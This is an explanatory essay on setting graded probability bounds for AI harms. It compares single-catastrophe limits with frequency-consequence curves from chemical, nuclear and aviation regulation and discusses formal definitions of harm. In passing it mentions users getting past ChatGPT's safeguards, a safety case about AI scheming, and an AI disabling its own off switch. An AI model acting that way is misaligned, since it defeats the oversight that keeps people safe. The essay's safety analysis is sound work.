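# Graded probability bounds for AI harms of different severity: tiers, frequency-consequence curves and gaming at the boundaries

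## One catastrophe limit or several: the background

A probability bound on harm limits how likely an AI system may be to cause harm within a stated period. The simplest kind sets one limit for one catastrophe, such as an accident that kills 1,000 people or more. A graded bound sets a separate limit for each size of harm, with stricter limits for greater harms. Graded bounds come from the regulation of major hazards such as chemical plants, where a "limit line" caps the yearly frequency of accidents according to how many people they kill. Choosing between the two kinds has become a practical question for AI because some researchers want AI systems to carry mathematical safety guarantees, and anyone writing such a guarantee must state which harm it covers.

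### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this line of work its name and general form. It argues that red-teamers, who try to provoke failures before a system's release, can miss important ones. For example, OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its launch. A guaranteed-safe system would instead come with a proven limit, or at least a reliable upper bound, on how often it does something unacceptable.

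Producing that bound takes three components. The world model is a mathematical model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because some things, above all human behaviour, are hard to capture in a single trustworthy distribution. The guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set. The safety specification is a formal statement of what the system must not cause, or may cause only with at most a stated probability. In the paper's notation, it assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a policy, the rule by which the AI picks its actions. That number can be the probability of a forbidden outcome. The verifier computes or bounds the number, and the system meets its specification if the result lies in a permissible range, such as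 below one in a million.

One of the paper's examples is DNA synthesis. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and the check tests whether a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the world model behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand and 25 steps, that is about 97.5%. This leaves up to about a 2.5% chance of failure, far more than a limit of one in a million would allow.

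All this is still research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its topics. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, has run a programme on it since mid-2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, its director, Ammann, reports that £18 million once meant for fine-tuning machine-learning models now goes to tools for formal modelling and verification. Ammann also reports that timely international agreement on a verified "gatekeeper" for powerful AI looks less likely than it did. One example of a specification in the thesis is an upper bound on the probability of "a harmful outcome" relative to doing nothing, regardless of how harmful the outcome is.

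### Harm as a yes-or-no event

That example uses a binary harm predicate, a yes-or-no definition of harm that ignores how large the harm is. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out in detail what a verifier can do with such a predicate. In its setting, an AI agent proposes actions and a guardrail blocks any action whose chance of harm is too high. The harm variable is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not.

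Nobody knows the true chance of harm, because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them right. If the guardrail averages their forecasts, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it takes the most alarming forecast, it never understates the risk, but one far-fetched theory can block everything. So they weigh predicted harm against plausibility. When the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, they pick the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. When the data shift over time, as they do if the agent's own choices affect what it sees, they keep a limited set of theories that the evidence supports well enough and take the highest harm probability in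 the set. The designer can choose the confidence with which this bound holds, but higher confidence makes the guardrail more cautious. The guardrail then compares the bound with a threshold.

They tested the idea on a toy problem, a slot machine with ten arms that "explodes" if a single payout exceeds a set amount. The explosion is the harm, and the yes-or-no predicate for it comes from applying a cut-off to the size of the payout. A payout slightly over the cut-off therefore counts the same as one far over it. This loses nothing in the toy problem, because either payout ends the game. Outside the toy problem, an accident that kills 1,000 people is a different event from one that kills a million, but a predicate with its cut-off at 1,000 deaths does not distinguish between them.

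Later work in the same line of research also treats harm as a single event. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action leads to harmful or otherwise unacceptable consequences and checks it against one threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Their theorem applies to any harmful event that meets its conditions, but only to one event at a time. Most of the safety benchmarks surveyed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) don't distinguish levels of severity either. Of the 210 surveyed, 36 do, and 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for the levels they chose.

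### Severity, probability and frequency

Severity is the size of a harm. A severity measure, written H, assigns each possible course of events a number for that size, which in the examples below is a count of deaths. Probability is the chance that an event happens at least once in a stated period. Frequency is the expected number of events per year. For rare events, the yearly probability and the frequency are nearly equal, so "once in a million years" and "a yearly chance of one in a million" are interchangeable. For common events they differ. If accidents are independent and happen once a year on average, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63%.

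*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends calling a failure rate on a test set an observed frequency or a sample proportion rather than a probability, because "probability" can lead readers to extend the result to conditions nobody tested.

The exceedance probability, P(H ≥ s), is the chance that harm H is at least s. Suppose that each year a system has a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10 people and, as a separate possibility, a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1,000. Its exceedance probability is 1.1% at 10 deaths, because the larger accident also counts, and 0.1% at 1,000. The probability never increases as s rises. The measure also works for harms that can only be ranked by level, such as damage to a reputation. For these, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, uses the probability of reaching level k or higher.

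*R-BED* also requires the analyst to fix the pathway to harm, the unit of exposure, the time horizon and the definition of the consequence before any of these numbers is meaningful. Every bound discussed here therefore covers a stated system over a stated period. The slot machine experiment shows why the period matters. One guardrail used the true odds and a threshold of 0.1 per action, but it still let the machine explode often. A chance of 0.1 per action becomes about 0.93 over the 25 actions of a full game. Holding the whole game to 0.1 would require a limit of roughly 0.004 per action.

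The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets two separate thresholds, one that applies to each query the guardrail checks and one that applies to the harm from the deployment as a whole. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before renewal. This makes the proof easier but does not reduce the total risk. A hundred one-year licences, each with a one-in-a-million risk, add up to a risk of about one in ten thousand. Risk adds up in the same way across a thousand copies of a system if each copy gets the full allowance.

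### Three systems under one limit

Suppose a regulator adopts the rule that an AI system may cause 1,000 or more deaths at most once in a million years. Developers apply for approval of three systems, each of which can go wrong in exactly one way.

| Yearly chance of the accident | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 9 | passes |
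| 2 in a million | 1,000 | 0.002 | fails |
| 0.9 in a million | 8 billion | 7,200 | passes |

The only system that fails has by far the lowest expected death toll. Many people want to weigh large disasters more heavily than their expected deaths, but doing so does little to justify the verdicts. To prefer the 900-death system over the one that fails, the regulator would have to regard 1,000 deaths as more than 5,000 times as bad as 900, since the smaller accident is 5,000 times as likely. To prefer the system that could kill everyone over the one that fails, it would have to regard human extinction as less than about two and a quarter times as bad as the loss of 1,000 people.

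Changing the cut-off or the probability limit does not help much either. With a cut-off of 900 deaths, the first system fails, but one that kills 899 people passes. With a cut-off of one death and the same one-in-a-million limit, the rule would exclude any fleet of self-driving cars. The regulator could exclude the extinction risk by tightening the limit to one in a billion, but an accident with 1,000 deaths would then have to meet the same standard as human extinction. No single pair of size and probability suits harms that range from a few deaths to eight billion.

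### The case for a single predicate

Still, the single predicate has advantages. The first is that people can define it without a common scale for harm. Bengio and colleagues deliberately take no position on what harm is; any definition works if it sorts outcomes into harmful and not harmful. A graded bound also requires ranking harms by severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) does this with a table of six severity levels that sets deaths alongside financial losses, lost jobs, environmental damage and social disruption, and someone has to defend each of those equivalences.

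A proof about one event is also shorter than a proof about many, and the world model only has to predict whether the line is crossed, not how many people die. Dalrymple and colleagues list as a benefit of their approach that regulators and the public can inspect a specification and challenge its assumptions, and a specification with one event and one probability bound is about as easy to challenge as any. A yes-or-no limit is also the natural form for some dangers. Human extinction has no degrees of severity, and a severity scale would add little to a rule against an AI system disabling its own off switch.

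The saving in definition is smaller than it looks, though, because a predicate such as "severe harm" still needs a cut-off. Google DeepMind built a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, around that term. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case neither formally defines the term nor classifies harms by type or likelihood. The reviewers contrast this with car safety, where they would expect a scale of injuries. In related work, the company places severe harm between harms that happen regularly and existential risks, and leaves the exact threshold to society. Society may be the right body to decide, but a verifier cannot bound the probability of severe harm until the threshold is set.

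### The graded alternative

A graded bound replaces the single pair of size and probability with a limit L(s) that becomes stricter as s grows:

**P(H ≥ s) ≤ L(s) for every severity cut-off s**

With one cut-off, this is the single predicate again. With three, the regulator could keep its rule for 1,000 deaths and add limits of once in ten thousand years for 100 or more deaths and once in a billion years for a million or more. These figures are illustrative. All three systems in the table now fail, and the amounts by which they exceed their limits make more sense than the old verdicts did. The 900-death system is over by a factor of 100, the extinction risk by a factor of 900, and the only system that failed before by a factor of two.

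The guaranteed-safe framework allows for this. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "societal risk curve", by which society could mandate how often per year events of given magnitudes may occur. The mathematics of the yes-or-no papers also applies, since "at least 1,000 deaths" and "at least a million deaths" are each yes-or-no events. In the 2024 method for shifting data, the set of plausible theories depends on the evidence, not on which event is being bounded, so a single set gives bounds that hold for all the cut-offs at once, with no loss of confidence. But the theories must forecast how bad an accident would be as well as whether it happens. Each new cut-off also requires another decision about how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann lists how to make such decisions legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect as one of the programme's unsolved problems.

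## How major-hazard regulators limit frequency by consequence

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have used graded limits for decades. Those who regulate chemical plants usually use the F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N. The curve gives the same information as the exceedance probability P(H ≥ s), with deaths as the severity measure and a frequency in place of a probability.

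### Building an F-N curve

An analyst first lists the accidents that could happen at a site, then estimates the death toll and frequency of each. The table gives these estimates for an invented chemical plant with five possible accidents, sorted by death toll. Frequencies are per million years.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) | Dutch limit at N |
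|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at a loading bay | 1 | 400 | 446.3 | 1,000 |
| Pipe rupture | 5 | 35 | 46.3 | 40 |
| Tank explosion | 10 | 9 | 11.3 | 10 |
| Toxic cloud over the site | 20 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Toxic cloud over a housing estate | 50 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The fourth column is the running total of the third, starting from the worst accident. Only the cloud over the housing estate kills 50 people, so F at 50 deaths is 0.3. Both toxic clouds kill 20 or more, so F at 20 deaths is 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. Adding the tank explosion raises F to 11.3 at 10 deaths, and the running total ends at 446.3, the total frequency of fatal accidents.

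These values form a descending staircase when plotted against N. The curve stays flat between one death toll and the next. For instance, no accident on the list kills between 11 and 19 people, so accidents with 11 or more deaths are as frequent as accidents with 20 or more. Analysts use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, because a frequency of 0.3 would be invisible next to one of 446 on ordinary axes.

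The curve also gives the expected death toll, which is the sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on. An accident that kills 20 people adds its frequency to F at every N from 1 to 20, so that frequency appears 20 times in the sum. For the invented plant the sum is 720 deaths per million years, the same as multiplying each death toll by its frequency and adding the results. Two plants with the same expected toll can still have very different curves.

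### Adding a limit line

A limit line is a ceiling over the whole curve. The usual form is

**F(N) ≤ C/N^α for every N**

where C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death and α is the slope. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − α log N, so the limit is a straight line on log axes. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls a line with α = 1 risk neutral, because ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. At α = 2, where ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer, it calls the line risk averse.

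The last column of the table applies the Dutch limit for industrial plants, which has C = 10⁻³ per year and α = 2. The plant exceeds the limit at 5 deaths and at 10. An analyst only has to check the listed death tolls, because the plant's curve is flat between them while the limit keeps falling, so each step is highest relative to the limit at its right-hand end.

Each of the five accidents alone is rarer than the limit at its own death toll, but the plant fails because their frequencies add up. This also affects which repair helps most. Making the pipe rupture rarer lowers the curve only at 5 deaths and below, while making the tank explosion rarer lowers it at 10 as well. If the operator cut the explosion's frequency from 9 to 2 per million years, the whole curve would fall below the limit.

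Some limit lines also have cut-offs. A vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths, for example, would rule out any plant that could kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely that was. A horizontal cut-off keeps the permitted frequency constant over a range of death tolls.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An operator whose risk is below the limit may still have to reduce it further. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy statement by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the risks people regard as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between these two. People put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, and expect the operator to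 keep it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On an F-N diagram, two limit lines separate the three regions.

In the ALARP band, the operator should adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001. According to Haugen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Risk acceptance criteria*, the regulator applies a multiplication factor of ten where the risk is close to the upper limit.

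This calculation justifies almost no spending to prevent the worst accident at the invented plant, the toxic cloud over the housing estate. That accident causes 15 expected deaths per million years. Preventing it altogether over a plant life of 30 years is worth about £450, or £4,500 with the factor of ten, and few safety measures against toxic releases cost so little.

HSE allows for this to some extent by accepting higher values for risks to which people are especially averse. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, on the British major accident hazard regulations, also cites guidance that judgements of gross disproportion should consider whether many people could die at once. A limit line protects against rare disasters more directly, because the operator must meet it even when a calculation based on expected deaths would favour doing nothing.

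### Farmer's curve for reactors

The limit line goes back to nuclear power. In 1967 F. R. Farmer presented a paper on where to build reactors at a symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), Farmer wanted engineers to judge reactor safety by probabilistic analysis, and he proposed an overall goal of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year. He also drew a line that capped the frequency of any particular accident according to its severity, which he measured by the amount of iodine-131, a volatile fission product, that the accident would release.

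Farmer's line had a slope of 1.5, so an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer. Its permitted contribution to the total risk (frequency times release) was therefore about a third as large. Later British papers used a slope of one, which made the permitted contribution equal at every size.

Farmer's line differed from an F-N curve because it applied to one accident at a time and measured consequences by the quantity of iodine released, not by the number of deaths, which also depends on how many people live nearby. Farmer expected only a few accidents at any reactor to come near the line, and he expected those few to cause most of the premature deaths. Estimating the risk to the public required a further calculation. Beattie (1975) assumed a reactor that conformed to the line, calculated the highest risk to any individual and suggested that it would be negligible.

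About a decade after Farmer's paper, G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits on deaths themselves. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent, he thought it reasonable for the total risk of early deaths from nuclear reactors to be roughly comparable with the risk from meteorites. He assumed that Britain would have 100 reactors and allotted each a hundredth of the total. For cancers that kill years later, he drew a separate, looser curve, using a factor of 30 between a death today and a death in ten years.

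### The Dutch and British limits

The Dutch line, F ≤ 10⁻³/N² per year, applies to each facility, such as a chemical plant or a filling station for liquefied petroleum gas. TU Delft describes it as a reference for the authorities that assess the risk to people living nearby. An authority may accept a plant above or below the line but must justify the decision either way, so the invented plant could still go ahead. The Dutch rules on individual risk give authorities less discretion. At a new site, the plant may impose at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death on a person who was always present at a nearby home or school.

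TU Delft also shows how a limit for one plant can follow from a limit for a whole country. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed that for any hazardous activity,

**E + kσ ≤ 100β**

where E is the expected number of deaths a year nationwide and σ is its standard deviation. The factor k, set at 3, expresses aversion to large accidents. The policy factor β is lower for risks that people do not choose and do not benefit from.

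Suppose the country has M independent plants, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national death toll is then about n√(Mp). When accidents are rare this is much larger than the expected toll, nMp, so the condition reduces to kn√(Mp) ≤ 100β. Solving for p gives

**p ≤ (100β/k)² / (Mn²)**

The slope is 2 because the standard deviation grows with n but only with the square root of p. With k = 3, β = 0.03 and 1,000 plants, the limit is 10⁻³/n², which is the Dutch line, though the match does not prove that the Dutch government derived its line this way. The limit per plant depends strongly on the number of plants. With 2,000 plants, C would have to be half as large.

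Britain's criterion is a single point rather than a line. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The criterion covers a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. The level comes from the risk posed by the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

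The British number has little legal force of its own. HSE calls its criteria guidelines for common-sense use, not rigid benchmarks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* states that the regulator does not enforce reductions in risks that are "purely societally based", where the concern is how many people could die together rather than the danger to any one of them. HSE asks operators to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. Even so, Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, report that industry widely uses the 2001 document to set the boundaries between its risk regions.

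At 50 deaths, the two countries' limits are far apart:

| | Highest frequency of accidents with 50 or more deaths | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch line | 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year | once in 2.5 million years |
| British criterion | 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year | once in 5,000 years |

The British limit is 500 times looser than the Dutch one. The frequency of the invented plant's worst accident is three-quarters of the Dutch limit and less than a six-hundredth of the British one. The gap grows with the death toll. If the British point is extended into a line with a slope of one, the British limit for N deaths is 10N times the Dutch one, or 10 times at one death and 10,000 times at a thousand.

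The British and Dutch limits differ partly because they serve different purposes. The British criterion marks the top of the tolerable region, and an operator below it still has to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Dutch line marks the level above which an authority needs a special justification. HSE also uses different criteria for proposed housing near chemical plants, because refusing permission costs little compared with altering a site that already has neighbours.

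But these differences in purpose hardly explain a factor of 500. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, an article by a safety consultancy, finds that the upper limits of different regulators span a factor of over 100 and questions the merits of the Dutch line because it is so restrictive. Anyone borrowing a limit for AI from the chemical industry therefore has to choose between figures that are orders of magnitude apart.

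### Limits on single events: aircraft and reactors

The Dutch and British limits apply to the combined frequency of all accidents of a given size or larger at one site, while aviation regulators limit each event separately. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts a large aircraft's "failure conditions" into classes by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each condition in a class.

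| Class | Typical effects | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | 10⁻³ |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

The scale stops at "catastrophic", so a failure that kills ten people has the same limit as one that kills 500.

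The numbers are guidance, and manufacturers may show compliance by other means. The binding text is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules, which the FAA (2024) amended the same week it issued the circular. That section states the limits in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and, whatever its calculated probability, must not result from a single failure. The FAA treats meeting the numbers as "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. It also accepts up to three times the limit for the two most severe classes. The calculations exclude the probability of crew error, which the agency does not consider feasible to quantify.

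Limits on individual failure conditions do not cap the total risk. If an aircraft had 100 different catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the total would be 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would then suffer one catastrophe a year on average, even though every failure condition complied with its limit. Risk matrices, which are tables that rate each event by a severity band and a likelihood band, have the same limitation. TU Delft points out that they generally ignore the combined effect of several possible events.

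The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the events. Suppose the invented plant had ten similar pipes, each of which ruptured 10 times per million years and killed five people each time. Counted separately, each pipe would pass a limit of 40 ruptures per million years, but the ten would fail if they were grouped as a single event called "pipe rupture", with a frequency of 100. A cumulative limit gives the same result either way, because it applies to the total frequency. The bound P(H ≥ s) ≤ L(s) is cumulative in this sense, so a developer who copied the aviation table for an AI system would be adopting a weaker kind of rule than this bound.

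A 1978 Canadian proposal for nuclear regulation, which Griesmeyer and Okrent describe, divided radiation doses into bands and limited the total frequency of all the events in each band. To allow for uncertainty in the estimates, it also barred applicants from assuming that a safety system would be unavailable less than one time in a thousand.

The current American method for advanced reactors combines limits on single events with cumulative limits. NEI (2019), guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry group, covers reactors other than the usual light-water type. It groups accident sequences with the same starting event, plant response and release into families and adds up the frequencies within each family. It then compares each family with a "frequency-consequence target", which relates frequency per year per plant (which may contain several reactors) to the radiation dose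 at the site boundary over 30 days.

The target allows a dose of 1 rem at a frequency of one in 100 a year, 25 rem at one in 10,000 and 750 rem at one in two million. Griesmeyer and Okrent give 200 to 400 rem to the whole body as a lethal dose. Straight lines on log axes join the three points, with slopes of about 1.4 and 1.6, close to Farmer's 1.5. Applicants also keep sequences rarer than one in two million a year in the analysis, to check for "cliff edge effects", where a slightly rarer event would have far worse consequences.

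Under the NEI guidance, designers and reviewers use the target to find the events that matter most and to see how much margin the design has, not as a pass-or-fail line. The guidance also sorts events into categories by frequency, with boundaries at one in 100 and one in 10,000 a year. If an estimate's uncertainty range extends across a boundary, the applicant evaluates the event in both categories.

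The total risk has to meet three further targets, which add up all the events at a plant:

- The total frequency of doses above 0.1 rem at the site boundary should not exceed once a year.
- The average individual risk of early death within a mile of the site boundary must not exceed 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.
- The average individual risk of a fatal cancer within ten miles must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

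According to NEI, the dose target mainly controls frequent small releases, while the two targets on deaths are most effective against rare large ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has endorsed the next revision of the guidance as one acceptable method, so a licence applicant may propose a different method.

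## Measuring the severity of harm from AI

Chemical plants and reactors mostly harm people in a few well-known ways, so their regulators can measure severity in deaths or radiation dose. AI systems could do harm in many more ways, often through people who misuse them. Before anyone can define severity tiers for AI, the severity measure H needs a unit, a rule for adding up harm from separate events, a baseline to compare outcomes with, and a rule for harm that people do with a system's help.

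### Units and totals

Deaths are the easiest unit to check, but counting only deaths gives a fraud that ruins a million people a severity of zero. Measuring harm in money includes the fraud, but losing $1,000 matters far more to a poor family than to a rich one. Counting the people affected shows how far a data leak has spread, but it treats a leaked email address the same as a broken leg.

None of these units reflects who bears the harm. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms people at random, while the other harms only members of one identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. The total harm is the same, but most people would feel quite differently about the two policies. The paper proposes listing in advance the groups that need protection, and adding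 a penalty to the total if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population's average by a set margin.

H can measure the harm from a single event or the total harm over a period, whatever its unit. Suppose a fleet of self-driving lorries causes an average of 1,000 independent fatal accidents a year, each killing one person. An F-N curve counts accidents, so it shows 1,000 a year with one or more deaths and none with two or more. But the chance that the fleet kills at least 900 people in a year is above 99.9%. A limit on the yearly total would therefore affect this fleet even though a limit on large accidents never would.

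The *AI Incident Tracker*, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository, rates the severity of each reported incident, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026), another MIT project, instead asked 272 experts how much harm each of 24 risks would do in total over five years.

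Total harm fits the bound P(H ≥ s) better than a per-event count, because H assigns a number to a whole course of events. A per-event count also needs a rule for where one event ends and the next begins, which a developer could exploit. But total harm grows with use, so a system with a million users reaches any cut-off sooner than an equally safe one with a thousand.

### Harm compared with what?

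A death toll doesn't show how many of those people would have died anyway. Two formal accounts of harm deal with this problem differently.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the definition most widely accepted in philosophy, by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a chosen default action, such as giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice. With U for the person's well-being,

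**harm = max(0, U under the default action − U as things turned out)**

averaged over what might have happened under the default. Benefits do not cancel harms in this formula, so saving one patient does not make up for killing another.

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of well-being, d, instead of a default action. It extends the yes-or-no definition in their *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). An action does harm only if it caused the outcome, and the amount is

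**harm = max(0, min(d, U under the alternative) − U as things turned out)**

for whichever alternative makes the harm largest.

Both papers test their accounts on a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way 20% of patients die, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

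| | Patients who die | Patients harmed, Richens and colleagues (default: no treatment) | Patients harmed, Beckers and colleagues (default: cured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues say Treatment 1 harms nobody, because no patient does worse with it than without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so they count 10% as harmed.

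Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the others. Of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived on Treatment 2, which makes 16% of all patients. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, including patients the disease would have killed later. Without treatment, half the patients die, and 92% of them would have survived on at least one of the treatments, which gives the 46% in the first row.

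Both accounts explain the doctors' preference, but they differ on doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, Richens and colleagues' measure counts no harm when a doctor treats nobody. It would therefore favour no treatment over Treatment 2, although far more patients would die. Richens and colleagues can answer by choosing a different default. If Treatment 1 is already standard practice, withholding it harms 30% of patients.

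They object that the rival account sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models. Beckers and colleagues prove that the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists consider intractable, because computing time is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They do not expect this to be a major obstacle in practice, since many cases of interest involve few variables.

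The default level of well-being is also open to dispute. Beckers and colleagues imagine a patient who can either stay on a drug that keeps her stable at half of full well-being or have surgery that will probably cure her but might kill her. The drug does more expected harm than the surgery if the default is full health, but no harm if the default is the state she has grown used to.

The example specification in the *Safeguarded AI* thesis limits harm relative to doing nothing, so it has the same weakness as a default of no treatment. That baseline suits a new system that nobody depends on yet. But if an AI system already runs a hospital's intensive care, doing nothing could kill patients without counting as harm.

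Outcome statistics are not enough to calculate H, whichever account a specification adopts. A clinical trial would show that 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated patients die. The treatment could have harmed nobody, if every treated patient who died would have died anyway, or it could have harmed 20%, if they would all have lived without it. The trial could not distinguish the two treatments. The 10% in the table assumes that each treatment's effect is independent of whether the patient would have recovered untreated, so a cautious verifier would use 20%.

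Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. The world model must therefore represent causes as well as forecast outcomes.

### Harm through misuse

The choice of account also determines how much harm a system is responsible for when people misuse it. Suppose a terrorist group has a 2 in 10,000 yearly chance of carrying out a poison attack on its own, and a 3 in 10,000 chance with instructions from an AI system. The limit for attacks of that size is 2 in 10,000. The system fails if H includes every attack in which the group used it, but passes if H includes only the attacks it made possible, which have a probability of 1 in 10,000.

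The definition by Richens and colleagues, with refusal to help as the default, gives the lower figure, and the one by Beckers and colleagues gives the higher. Under the Beckers definition, the system's instructions cause the attack even if the group could have found them in a library, just as Treatment 2 causes the death of a patient whom the disease would have killed. The group also causes the attack, and the definition assigns the full harm to both the system and the group.

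The gap widens when several companies offer similar systems. If five systems would all give the same instructions, nothing changes when only one refuses, so each does no harm compared with its own refusal. A regulator who wants to limit the risk from AI as a whole could instead use refusal by all five as the default.

### The MIT five-level scale

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated severity on a scale published by MIT FutureTech, a research group. The scale covers ten kinds of harm.

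| Kind of harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Substantial | 4 Severe | 5 Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | minor injuries at most | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 1–99 casualties | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | brief local disruption at most | moderate to significant local disruption | regional disruption, failure of critical services | regional to national collapse | continental to global collapse |
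| Property damage | under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1–100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Direct financial loss | under $10,000 | $10,000–$1 million | $1–100 million | $100 million–$10 billion | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |
| Environment | minor and reversible at most | mostly or partly reversible | long-term to ecosystem-wide | ecosystem collapse, irreversible habitat damage | continental devastation to global collapse |
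| Toxic or malicious content | moderately offensive at most | highly offensive, or misinformation that affects thousands | harassment or incitement to violence that affects thousands | large coordinated attacks to mass radicalisation | breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
| Differential treatment | noticeable bias at most | clear to systemic discrimination | widespread to institutionalised discrimination | systemic oppression to near-apartheid | systemic oppression worldwide |
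| Human and civil rights | limited restrictions at most | significant to severe restrictions on thousands | major to widespread violations against thousands | systematic violations to near-total suppression, up to millions of people | complete abolition of rights to global catastrophe |
| Democratic norms | minor violations at most | election interference, widespread misinformation | systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | global collapse of democracy, or permanent authoritarian rule |
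| Privacy | contained breach of basic data at most | identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | identifiable data on up to 1 million | over 1 million people, to the collapse of privacy in a society | total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

The scale builds on a harm taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses the same taxonomy for its incident tracker and has since added categories for psychological harm, damage to people's knowledge and beliefs, and child sexual exploitation.

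The cut-offs need some repair before they could be used in a specification. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fall into any level. Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so a graded bound with one limit per level would set the same limit for a plane crash as for the loss of a large city.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart explains its summary figures with a made-up risk that scores 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points for levels 1 to 5. Adding the points from level 5 down gives the exceedance probabilities, which are 5% for level 5, 20% for level 4 or worse, 50% for level 3 or worse and 80% for level 2 or worse. A graded bound could limit each of these probabilities directly.

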